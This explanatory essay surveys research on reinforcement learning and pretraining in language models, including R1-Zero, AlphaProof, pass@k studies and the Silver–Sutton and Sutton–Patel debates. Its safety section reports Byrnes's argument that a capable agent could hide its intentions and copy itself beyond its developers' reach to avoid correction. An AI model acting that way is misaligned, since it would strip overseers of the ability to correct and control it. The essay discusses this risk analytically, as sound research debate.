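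Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, so the run's 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million answers. The model was tested on the 30 problems from the two 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Its score on a single attempt rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent during training, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. Both of these later scores are far above the average human contestant's.

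The model, R1-Zero, also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. The training did not reward length or checking, but longer answers were right more often. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

For the public model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added thousands of examples with a more conversational style of reasoning. An early version trained on them scored only 59.0 on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. After more rounds of fine-tuning and RL, the final model scored 79.8. R1-Zero still scored higher than the final model on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1 against 78.8), but much lower on a test of following instructions (46.6 against 83.3). The examples therefore helped more clearly with following instructions than with mathematics.

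R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason well without being fine-tuned to imitate worked solutions. It is weaker evidence that models can do without human data in general, because its pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models "inherently have substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which RL can unlock.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems, is closer to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from self-play and search. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), its network of 3 billion weights first learned to predict 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. The network then imitated about 300,000 steps from proofs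 that people had written in Lean. Silver and Sutton describe this data as around a hundred thousand proofs.

The main stage needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. A version of Google's Gemini model therefore translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

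For each statement, the network proposes next steps and estimates how many more the proof needs, and a tree search explores the most promising. The reward is −1 for every step, so a 12-step proof scores −12 and a shorter one scores higher. When the search finds a proof or disproof, the network learns to predict its steps. It does not learn from failed attempts. AlphaProof went on to generate the hundred million proofs that Silver and Sutton cite, but one tenth of every training batch still came from the human-written proofs.

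At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof had more help and far more time than the contestants, who get nine hours for all six problems. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. It then spent two to three days on each problem it solved, updating its weights as it practised on many variations of that problem.

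### Did training add anything new?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this kind of training lets a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

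pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem in one attempt, and pass@256 measures whether it can solve the problem in 256 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, was trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on those and on 821 others.

| RL steps | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
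|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training quadrupled the one-attempt score on the practice problems and nearly tripled it on the new ones, but it lowered the scores on 256 attempts by about three and five points, respectively. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern across several families of models, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-weight model eventually solved 23 of the 30 problems before this training and 19 after it, all among the original 23.

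A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. A model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. Training raises the first rate to 60 per cent but lowers the second to 0.1 per cent, because the unusual approach that the second problem needs rarely worked during training. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5 to 30 per cent, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96 to 61 per cent.

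Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a pretrained model choose good solutions more often but does not extend what it can solve. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, however, scored higher than the pretrained model at every number of attempts. Contrary to the usual argument, imitation added abilities here and trial and error did not, although R1 had developed those solutions partly through RL.

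A model that gets 256 attempts at a numerical answer may reach it by guessing. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest primary-school-level problems that the model had solved before reinforcement learning, and found sound reasoning at least once for 24 of 25. The pattern was the same on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck. But a model that is right once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. For most practical purposes, getting the model to give that answer most of the time is the harder part.

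Sharpening can also amount to a new ability when a task has many steps. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes about one attempt in a million, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95 per cent, it completes 36 per cent of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports this view with theory and experiments, finding that RL on sub-tasks a model can already solve builds chains of reasoning that the pretrained model lacked.

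That depends on the model combining its skills, and other experiments found that it often can't. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately mostly failed on problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL extended a model's skill to chains of three to five sub-problems if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on whole tasks because this also improves the separate skills, while training the skills alone may not be enough. The 20-step calculation is therefore too optimistic unless some practice problems require linking steps.

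### Longer runs and later tests

Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, compared with DeepSeek's 10,400, and left open whether much more training would change their result. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested families of programming problems that the pretrained model had failed on every attempt. The reward stayed near zero for a long stretch of training, and then accuracy rose abruptly to nearly perfect. This is the clearest counterexample to a fixed limit, though the tasks were synthetic and narrow.

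A model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all marked wrong. According to *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), models can still learn problems they have never solved if the reward is fine-grained, for instance if it gives credit for each test a program passes.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used imitation to help models with problems at the edge of their ability. In each of three rounds, they identified such problems, fine-tuned the model on 20 worked solutions from a teacher, then continued with RL. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models, while RL alone lowered it by 0.5. Because the gain depended on a few dozen worked examples, the result supports combining imitation with RL more than it supports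 RL alone. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly found that adding a stage of training between pretraining and RL improved performance on hard, unfamiliar tasks by 10.8 per cent over RL alone.

Two papers from November 2026 again report sharpening, but on thinner evidence. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma calls one test "decisive". A 14-billion-weight model's score on one attempt rose by 2.1 points, while its score on 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a model with about a billion weights through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Its score rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent on one attempt and from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent on 256 attempts.

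Bangera and Gupta take this as proof that the knowledge was already there. That was true for most of the problems, but the trained model also solved over two fifths of those the untrained model had missed in 256 attempts. Their other evidence is stronger. They trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and these worked about equally well at every stage of training, so training had not noticeably improved how the model represented errors internally.

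AlphaProof was trained at a much larger scale. After its main training, it solved about 30 per cent of past olympiad problems with 300 steps of search per problem. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search, so in this case training did extend what the system could solve. AlphaProof had 80 million problems of widely varying difficulty, a search that could find solutions the network alone would miss, and about 80,000 processor-days of training on Google's AI chips. The experiments with small language models had none of these, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the method or about the systems that proved new research-level theorems in 2026.

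Even if Yue and colleagues are right that ordinary RL only makes a pretrained model's rare good answers more common, some of those answers may go beyond human competence, because a model may occasionally combine ideas in a way that no person has.

### How much a long attempt can teach

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, raised a different doubt in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He compared how much information a model receives from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of up to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A well-trained model can already infer most of this information from the preceding text, so each token of pretraining gives it about 3 bits.

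A right-or-wrong reward provides at most 1 bit of information per answer. For a 10,000-token answer, that is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For an agent that works through a million tokens before getting a reward, it is 3 million times less per token. The reward provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 1 per cent success rate, it provides about 0.08 bits per attempt on average.

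By the same arithmetic, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers brought it at most about 5.3 million bits of information about which were right. That is equivalent, by Ord's estimate, to fewer than 2 million tokens of text, or around a dozen novels. Yet its AIME score rose by 62 points. So few bits could hardly have taught it much mathematics, but they could have taught it which of its existing habits to rely on, as the sharpening view suggests.

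Ord thinks the main drawback of RL is a loss of breadth. Pretraining teaches a model about thousands of subjects that its developers never had in mind, while RL can take it far beyond human ability on a narrow task without helping much elsewhere. For example, DeepMind's Go program was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. He therefore expects new models to surprise their developers with abilities they weren't trained for less often than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did.

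Ord's calculation sets an upper limit on the information a model receives, and he lists reasons why the limit may matter less than it seems. Rewards can give partial credit, which raises the limit. Some bits are also more valuable than others, since knowing whether a task succeeded is almost always useful, unlike the exact wording of a hasty online comment. The count also excludes what a learner can work out by computation. AlphaGo Zero, for example, received one result per game but also learned from its own search at every turn.

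Another objection is that even if RL is always 30,000 times less informative than pretraining, and so needs more computation to reach a given level, each further tenfold increase in computation could still bring the same improvement. Returns diminish faster only if the information per token keeps falling, as it might when answers grow longer during training. Ord accepted that his argument could explain only part of the poor returns he saw. He separately estimated that using 10,000 times as much computation for RL improves results only as much as using 100 times as much when the model answers. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this estimate rests on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability has been falling quickly.

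### Learning from consequences without a reward

An agent can get more information from each action by learning from everything that happens next as well as from the final score. Many tasks have no automatic score. For example, a website may accept a form without indicating that one of the entries is wrong. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on the results of their own actions in such settings.

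Researchers began with recordings of experts doing a task, such as booking a flight online. At each point in a recording, the agent proposed several actions that differed from the expert's, carried them out and recorded the results. If it entered an invalid date, for example, the page might return an error message.

The agent learned from these records in two ways. In the first, it learned to predict the next state of the page from the current state and the action, using the same loss as in pretraining, and then learned to imitate the experts. There can be up to ten of these records for each expert action. In the second, the agent compared the results of its own actions with the results of the expert's, explained in writing why the expert's choice was better, and trained on the explanation and the choice together.

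Across eight environments, including websites, simulated households and tasks with many tools, agents trained in either way did better than agents that only imitated experts. They matched or beat pure imitation while using at most half as many expert recordings. Where a reward was available, RL also produced better results when it started from these agents.

This is experience in Sutton's sense, because the data come from the agent's own actions, but its role is limited. The agent tries alternatives only at points the expert reached, so it rarely sees the situations that follow a long series of its own mistakes. The expert's action also always counts as correct, so without a later stage of RL the agent cannot discover that its own choice was better.

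### Starting without human data

R1-Zero, AlphaProof and the agents trained on early experience all began with pretraining on human text. Yue and colleagues argue, but did not test, that RL on language tasks would be almost hopeless without this pretraining. A program choosing at random from 100,000 tokens has one chance in 10²⁵ of writing a particular five-token answer. In a run as long as R1-Zero's, it would almost certainly never earn a reward, so every update would be zero.

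Learning without human examples is easier in Go than in mathematics. A Go player chooses among far fewer options, and when two unskilled players meet, one of them still wins, so even the first games provide a signal to learn from. A system attempting a mathematics problem has no equally weak opponent to beat. StarCraft, where AlphaStar failed without human examples, fell between the two in difficulty.

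Yue and colleagues call the pretrained model's habits a double-edged sword. These habits make early successes possible, but they also determine what the model tries, so it will rarely try an approach foreign to human writing. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect agents to find more efficient ones through experience.

It is unclear how much human data a learner needs to get started. AlphaProof used 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, about a twentieth of what Olmo 3 used for general pretraining. But Gemini, which had learned from a much broader range of text, translated most of the problems AlphaProof practised on.

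## April 2025: Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton saw AlphaProof as an early sign of a new period in AI. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which they released in April 2025 as a preprint of a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, they predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from the results of their own actions. Silver and Sutton reason as follows:

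1. Developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system.
2. Progress that comes only from supervised learning on human data is already slowing.
3. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people now understand, so existing human data can't contain them.
4. Further progress needs data that improves as the agent improves, and any fixed method of generating artificial data will soon fall behind.
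5. An agent's own experience is data of this kind, so experience will become the main source of progress.

Either a shortage of text or a limit on what text can teach would justify looking for another source of data. Silver and Sutton hedge their claim about such a limit at the start of the essay, but later they write that agents trained with human feedback "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". That is too strong even for a model trained only to imitate human text, since it can combine facts that no single writer knew together.

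### Three periods

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI by how much of the field's effort went into RL. In the era of simulation, agents practised in simulators with exact rewards and equalled or beat people at backgammon, Go, poker and the racing game Gran Turismo. Their list of self-play successes also includes StarCraft II, although AlphaStar did badly without training on human games. These agents never progressed from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems. In the era of human data, language models could write poems, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, and most researchers gave up learning from experience for this breadth.

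They argue that in the exchange the field lost an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself, as AlphaZero did when it found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. Researchers also set aside much of the RL toolkit. Human raters replaced value functions, habits learned from text reduced the need to explore, and reasoning in human terms reduced the need for world models. Silver and Sutton expect the era of experience to combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's capacity for discovery. In the abstract of a November 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience*, Silver (2025) calls the transition "inevitable" and adds another example, DiscoRL, which discovered RL algorithms better than any that people had designed.

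### What the new agents would do differently

A chatbot typically answers a question and carries little over to the next conversation. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from one long stream of experience, as people do. Their example is a health assistant that follows a user's sleep, exercise and diet for months through wearable devices and adjusts its advice as trends emerge. Such an agent could take steps that look unhelpful at first to reach a long-term goal. A language tutor, for instance, might set conversations that a learner dislikes in order to raise their mark in a later exam.

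Besides exchanging text with users, the agents would run code and operate computers through the same screens people use. In science, they would point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

The agents' rewards would come from the consequences of their actions. Silver and Sutton count a person's report of whether a cake was tasty as a grounded reward, because it measures a result, whereas an expert's mark for the recipe is an opinion given in advance. They argue that relying on the expert's opinion usually sets an "impenetrable ceiling", because the agent can't discover recipes that the expert undervalues. That ceiling can still be above the expert's own ability, since experts can often recognise a good recipe that they couldn't have invented. Other grounded rewards include exam results for a tutor and carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on climate change. Silver and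 Sutton also sketch a way for users to adjust which signals count.

Finally, the agents would plan in ways that need not resemble human thought. Silver and Sutton suggest using a world model to tie the agents' reasoning to reality. Before recommending a local gym or a health podcast, the health assistant would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep.

### An agent trained on old beliefs

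To show the weakness of training agents on human thought, Silver and Sutton imagine agents trained on expert answers from earlier times. An agent trained on answers from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects. One from 1,000 years ago might explain it in terms of God, one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics, and one from 50 years ago in terms of quantum mechanics. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent without that contact with reality becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

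Mercury's orbit is a good test case for Silver and Sutton's argument, though they don't use it. The oval orbit slowly rotates, and Newton's laws, correctly applied, underestimate this rotation by about 43 arcseconds a century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. An agent trained to imitate the astronomers of 1725 would minimize its loss by answering as Newton would. If those astronomers graded its answers, they would mark down a guess at a better law, but telescope observations would eventually reveal the error in Newton's prediction.

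But the people who found and explained the error relied on other people's observations. Urbain Le Verrier found it in 1859 in records of Mercury crossing the Sun that other astronomers had kept since 1697, and Einstein explained it in 1915 without a new measurement. The example therefore shows only that somebody has to measure the world, not necessarily the learner. A learner that can't act still depends, as AlphaFold did, on what other people chose to measure.

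The same distinction affects Silver and Sutton's claim that new discoveries lie outside human data. A new theorem follows from published axioms, so finding it takes computation and a way to check the steps, but no new facts about the world. AlphaProof's hundred million proofs included no physical observations. Whether a new drug works usually can't be deduced from published work, so their argument is stronger for medicine than for mathematics.

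### Did progress from human data slow?

Epoch's forecast that public text will run out supports the claim about supply, but how much text is useful depends partly on the model. Patel and Han suspect that large models have enough spare capacity to learn from rough text that small models have too little capacity to use well. They also cite evidence that training dozens of times on a heavily filtered collection works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. If they are right, the amount of useful text grows somewhat as models get larger.

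Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data was "demonstrably slowing" but gave no measurement. OpenAI's models fitted that description for a while. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from RL and other training after pretraining. But SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI had pretraining problems, which it has since fixed. Cost was another reason to delay a new base model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how training for reasoning offered comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the price, and quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, as saying that pretraining "isn't dead". OpenAI's reliance on one base model therefore doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working, because a company would make the same choice if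 pretraining had only become the more expensive option.

The claim did not hold up for later models. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model, predict code held back from training. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, takes them as evidence that pretraining is still improving. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives the loss for one company's training method at four sizes, in bits per byte of text (lower is better).

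| Approximate training computation (operations) | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| 10²² | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

The loss fell at every step, but the last tenfold increase in computation brought less than half the improvement of the one before. Some flattening is inevitable because human writing is partly unpredictable. Magic promotes its methods to investors and customers, so its comparisons with rivals need some caution, but this concern applies less to the trend within its own models.

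Lower loss is also not the same as greater ability, although Raschka finds it "fascinating" how closely the two still move together. OpenAI's chart is arranged by date, so it doesn't show how much more computation each improvement took. Recent training sets also include a lot of text written by models, so neither result measures progress from human data alone.

### Data that improves with the agent

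A language model learns little from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, so it needs harder ones as it improves. A fixed set of practice problems therefore becomes less useful over time. In Go, a program that plays against itself gets harder problems automatically because its opponent improves at the same rate. A proof checker can verify a proof but doesn't supply harder problems, so AlphaProof relied on problems translated by Gemini. Outside games like Go, an agent's experience doesn't automatically improve as the agent does.

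Jiang (2025), in *The Era of Exploration*, accepts most of Silver and Sutton's case but argues that the scarce resource is the right kind of experience. Somebody has to choose which problems an agent meets, and the agent has to choose what to try within each. A learner that starts from nothing needs an enormous number of attempts. For the hardest problems of a given size, the minimum grows in proportion to

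S · A · H² / ε²

where S is the number of possible situations, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in the task, and ε how far the learner may fall short of the best policy. A task twice as long needs at least four times as many attempts. For a language model, S includes every possible beginning of a text, so the minimum is far out of reach.

Jiang therefore describes pretraining as an upfront "exploration tax". This would also explain why small models reason much better after copying the reasoning of larger ones. On this view, they have the capacity to reason well but rarely find good solutions by themselves. Jiang thinks better exploration could take models beyond the habits they acquire in pretraining. On Procgen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates, Jiang and colleagues doubled an agent's performance on unfamiliar levels by making it explore better. Jiang admits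 there are few such successes with language models so far.

Experience is harder to gather in the physical world. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports on a panel in Heidelberg where the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting an agent learn to control the magnets of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One bad attempt would send protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Another physicist, Kyle Cranmer, said RL suits cases where experiments are fast and almost free, but even harmless experiments on real equipment take time and money. Silver agreed that agents should learn where mistakes are small. In much of science, an agent's supply of experience may therefore grow more slowly than its ability to use it.

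### Do coding agents already fit the description?

Coding agents run their own programs, read the error messages and try again. In 2025, Silver and Sutton cited such feedback as a sign of the shift toward learning from experience. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 used more computation than pretraining the base model. Measured by computation, experience is already the larger part of some models' training, though Ord estimates that each unit of RL computation provides far less information than a unit of pretraining computation.

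The rewards are only partly grounded. A passed test shows that the program did what the test required, but somebody wrote the test beforehand, and the software's users may want something else. *Echo* (2026) points out that outside coding, deployed agents gather large amounts of experience but have no automatic way to judge whether an action achieved the user's aim. Zhang and colleagues, whose agents learned from early experience, wrote in 2025 that developers still trained most language agents on expert examples because they lacked reliable rewards.

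Long streams of experience are harder to find. Developers usually fix a model's weights before release, so the model itself doesn't learn from its work. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) connects the need for continued learning to Javed and Sutton's "Big World Hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much larger than any agent that it will always seem to be changing. But Silver and Sutton define RL broadly, allowing in a footnote for adaptation by any means, including to feedback in the model's context without a change of weights.

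An agent that keeps notes on its mistakes could meet that definition. In *Forage V2* (2026), agents record lessons from their runs in documents that people and other agents can inspect, criticise and adopt, and different Claude models can use each other's lessons. Such an agent acts in the world and learns from the results, but it mostly pursues one assignment at a time, and its reasoning began as an imitation of human reasoning. It falls well short of the health assistant that follows one person for months.

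### Risks and benefits for safety

Silver and Sutton warn that the new agents could displace workers, might be harder to interpret once they move away from human ways of thinking, and would act alone for long periods, giving people fewer chances to intervene. They also see advantages. An agent that keeps learning could adapt when hardware fails or a pandemic changes society, and could notice that its behaviour distresses people and change it. Developers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward, though success is not guaranteed. The slowness of physical trials might also limit how fast AI improves itself.

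Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agrees that powerful AI will come from RL agents but thinks Silver and Sutton are wrong about correcting them. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he accepts that developers can fix today's agents by watching what goes wrong, changing the reward and training again. He argues that an agent good enough at planning would plan around that correction, for example by hiding its intentions, and that correction would come too late if the agent had already copied itself out of its developers' reach.

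Byrnes also thinks that people can take the apparent kindness of current chatbots more or less at face value because the models learned it from human writing, and that agents trained mainly on experience would not acquire it this way. Silver and Sutton accept a pretrained language model as a foundation, so their agents might keep some of this kindness, but Byrnes already sees more callous behaviour in language models as RL contributes more to their abilities.

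## September 2025 to 2026: the claim that language models are the wrong starting point

In April 2025 Silver and Sutton treated existing language models as a good enough foundation for agents that learn by acting. By September Sutton was arguing that they are the wrong place to start. In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the host, Dwarkesh Patel, agreed that most future learning would come from experience and asked why that learning couldn't begin with a language model. Sutton's reasons concern both what a language model is and how researchers behave.

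### Goals and right answers

Sutton argues that a language model has no goal, because predicting the next token doesn't influence which token comes, and that without a goal, no reply is better than any other. He also denies that pretraining supplies any prior knowledge. To him, prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true or what works, which the learner can later check. He argues that a pretrained model has learned only what people tend to write and has nothing to check it against.

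For example, the call-centre program that copied the operators gives billing a probability of 80 per cent. This is an accurate description of what the operators do, but the probability becomes a belief about which desk solves the call only if someone records the results.

Developers now supply such results. When a program marks answers right or wrong, the probabilities from pretraining act as beliefs about which approach will earn the reward, and training corrects them, as in the algebra example. This fits Sutton's own definition of a prior. When Patel raised the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that such models have a goal, which is to find the proof. But he said mathematics is computation from known rules, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

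The objection therefore fails for models trained with RL on checkable tasks, but a narrower version still applies. Sutton also wants the learner to find out what was right during ordinary use. Past rewards have shaped a released model, but it usually receives none while it works, so its weights don't change if its advice to a customer fails.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) replies that imitation and reinforcement learning (RL) are continuous. He describes imitation as RL with an episode one token long, in which the model guesses a token and is rewarded for how well it predicted. Both methods do use the same gradient, but in imitation a person has already chosen the token, so the model never sees what a different choice would have led to. Patel accepts that matching a person's words is not a test against reality. He thinks the useful question is whether imitation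 helps a model learn from such tests later, and he compares Sutton's objection to telling someone not to pasteurise milk because it will be served cold.

### What a language model predicts

Sutton next argued that a world model predicts what will happen, while a language model predicts what a person would say. Patel pointed out that anyone can ask a language model how a user will probably respond. Sutton said that the model would answer but would not be surprised if the user did something else, because nothing in it would change.

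This answer combines a claim about what the model knows with a claim about whether it updates. The evidence from Othello moves and machine-learning experiments already counts against an absolute version of the first claim. *General agents need world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) adds a theoretical argument that an observer who knows an agent's goals and choices can work out a model of its environment. For instance, if an agent reliably pursues the easier of two goals, its choice shows which one it expects to reach. So if an agent built on a language model can achieve a wide range of goals, its choices contain information about what its actions cause, whatever data it started from. The argument does not support this conclusion where such agents fail.

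On updating, Patel replied that a model working through a mathematics problem often notices that an approach is wrong and starts again. It does this in its context, the text it can currently see, without changing its weights. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, agrees, and in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) he also counts the notes that coding agents keep in files as a form of learning during use.

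A language model stores far more data for each token in its context than for each token of its training text. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel calculates that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of weights for each training token. While reading, it holds about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, not learning, but they fit Karpathy's comparison of the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the context to working memory. However, a context has a limited length. Patel suggests giving a model a tool for fine-tuning itself and using RL to reward it for choosing useful material, though he doesn't know whether this would work. Researchers have told him that the simplest version, training on everything the model observes, works badly.

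### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton wants weights that keep changing mainly because of the big world hypothesis. Khurram Javed, then Sutton's student, explained it in a talk described in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023). For many problems, he said, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy. It has to use an approximation suited to the part of the world it is in, and replace it when it moves on. Sutton thinks this is why people become useful in a job only after some time, since nobody could have taught them in advance what their particular clients like.

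In another invented example, each broadband call can go to the billing desk or the cancellations desk. Billing always solves 60 per cent of these calls. Cancellations solves 80 per cent in months when it has money for refunds and 40 per cent in months when it has none, and the two kinds of month are equally common. A program that can store only one number per desk learns that each desk solves 60 per cent. If it then stops updating those numbers, it solves 60 per cent of calls whichever desk it picks. If it keeps updating them, it switches desks as the results change and solves nearly 70 per cent. A larger program could do as well without updating by checking the refund budget. The hypothesis is that the world always contains more causes like the refund budget than any program can store.

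Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the big world hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!*. They treat the world as an unlimited computer and the agent as a program running inside it, so that an agent of any size is smaller than its world. They score the agent by how much continued learning reduces its prediction errors, compared with a copy that stops learning. They prove that any agent that stops learning scores lower than it could have. Since the score rewards continued learning almost by definition, the proof shows that the hypothesis is coherent, but not how closely ordinary work resembles this setting.

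*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, the idea that large models converge on a shared representation of reality. If Huh and colleagues are right, an agent trained on a rich enough range of simulated worlds should cope with the real one without further learning.

Patel agrees with Sutton here and thinks an agent will need to learn on the job whether or not it starts as a language model. The hypothesis is therefore a limited argument against starting with one, because a large world is a reason to keep learning but not, by itself, a reason to start without human text.

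### Does human knowledge lock researchers in?

Sutton relies on history to get from continued learning to a rejection of language models. He says that nobody has to choose, in principle, between starting with human knowledge and using methods that scale, but that in practice people who start with human knowledge become attached to it, and others with more scalable methods overtake them. He admits that he is speculating about the psychology. His argument generalises from the cases in "The Bitter Lesson" and concerns researchers' habits more than any property of the networks.

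Starting from human behaviour can also slow the learner down. A call-centre program that begins with the operators' habits solves 58 calls in 100, against 53 for one that begins by choosing each desk with equal probability. In RL, the average push towards a desk is the probability of choosing it times the gap between its success rate and the program's overall rate. For cancellations, that is 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.58), or about 0.02, for the program with human habits, and 0.33 × (0.80 − 0.53), or about 0.09, for the other. The program with human habits therefore moves towards the best desk only a quarter as fast, even though it starts with a higher success rate.

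The case for starting from human data is stronger where random attempts almost never succeed. Karpathy worked on OpenAI's Universe, where programs that clicked at random rarely earned a reward, and now says the project came far too early. Developers today train computer-using agents successfully, but they start from a language model. This counts against Sutton's generalisation, because here the researchers who tried learning from experience first had to go back and start from a language model.

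Patel compares human data to fossil fuels, an analogy he takes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Fossil fuels will run out, he argues, but an economy could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. He also notes that AlphaGo was superhuman at Go even though it was first trained on human games, and that AlphaZero, which used no human games, was better but needed much more computation. He expects language models to reach general intelligence first and the systems they then build to follow Sutton's design. If so, Sutton would be right about the eventual method but wrong about the starting point for the first generally intelligent system.

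### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy concedes more to Sutton than Patel does. People wrote the pretraining text, curated the fine-tuning examples and tuned the mixture of RL tasks, so language models depend on human input at every stage. Karpathy agrees that nobody has a single algorithm that could learn from experience in the world. But he doubts the two examples usually given to show that one is possible. Go programs learned in a small, closed game, and animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could not do if it began by moving its muscles at random.

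Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can use internet documents to set billions of weights to useful values before RL begins. He compares the result to a ghost rather than an animal, meaning an imperfect replica distilled from human writing. He thinks developers might make these systems more like animals over time, but that the two might also stay as different as planes and birds.

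Patel shares Karpathy's conclusion but found a weakness in the comparison between pretraining and evolution. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution therefore seems to pass on a way of learning more than a body of knowledge, whereas pretraining passes on a great deal of knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining also teaches a network general methods, including how to learn from its context. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back when they need to go beyond what is on the internet, and would like to strip much of it out and keep a "cognitive core". This is close to Sutton's objection to human knowledge, but Karpathy would still use pretraining to build the core.

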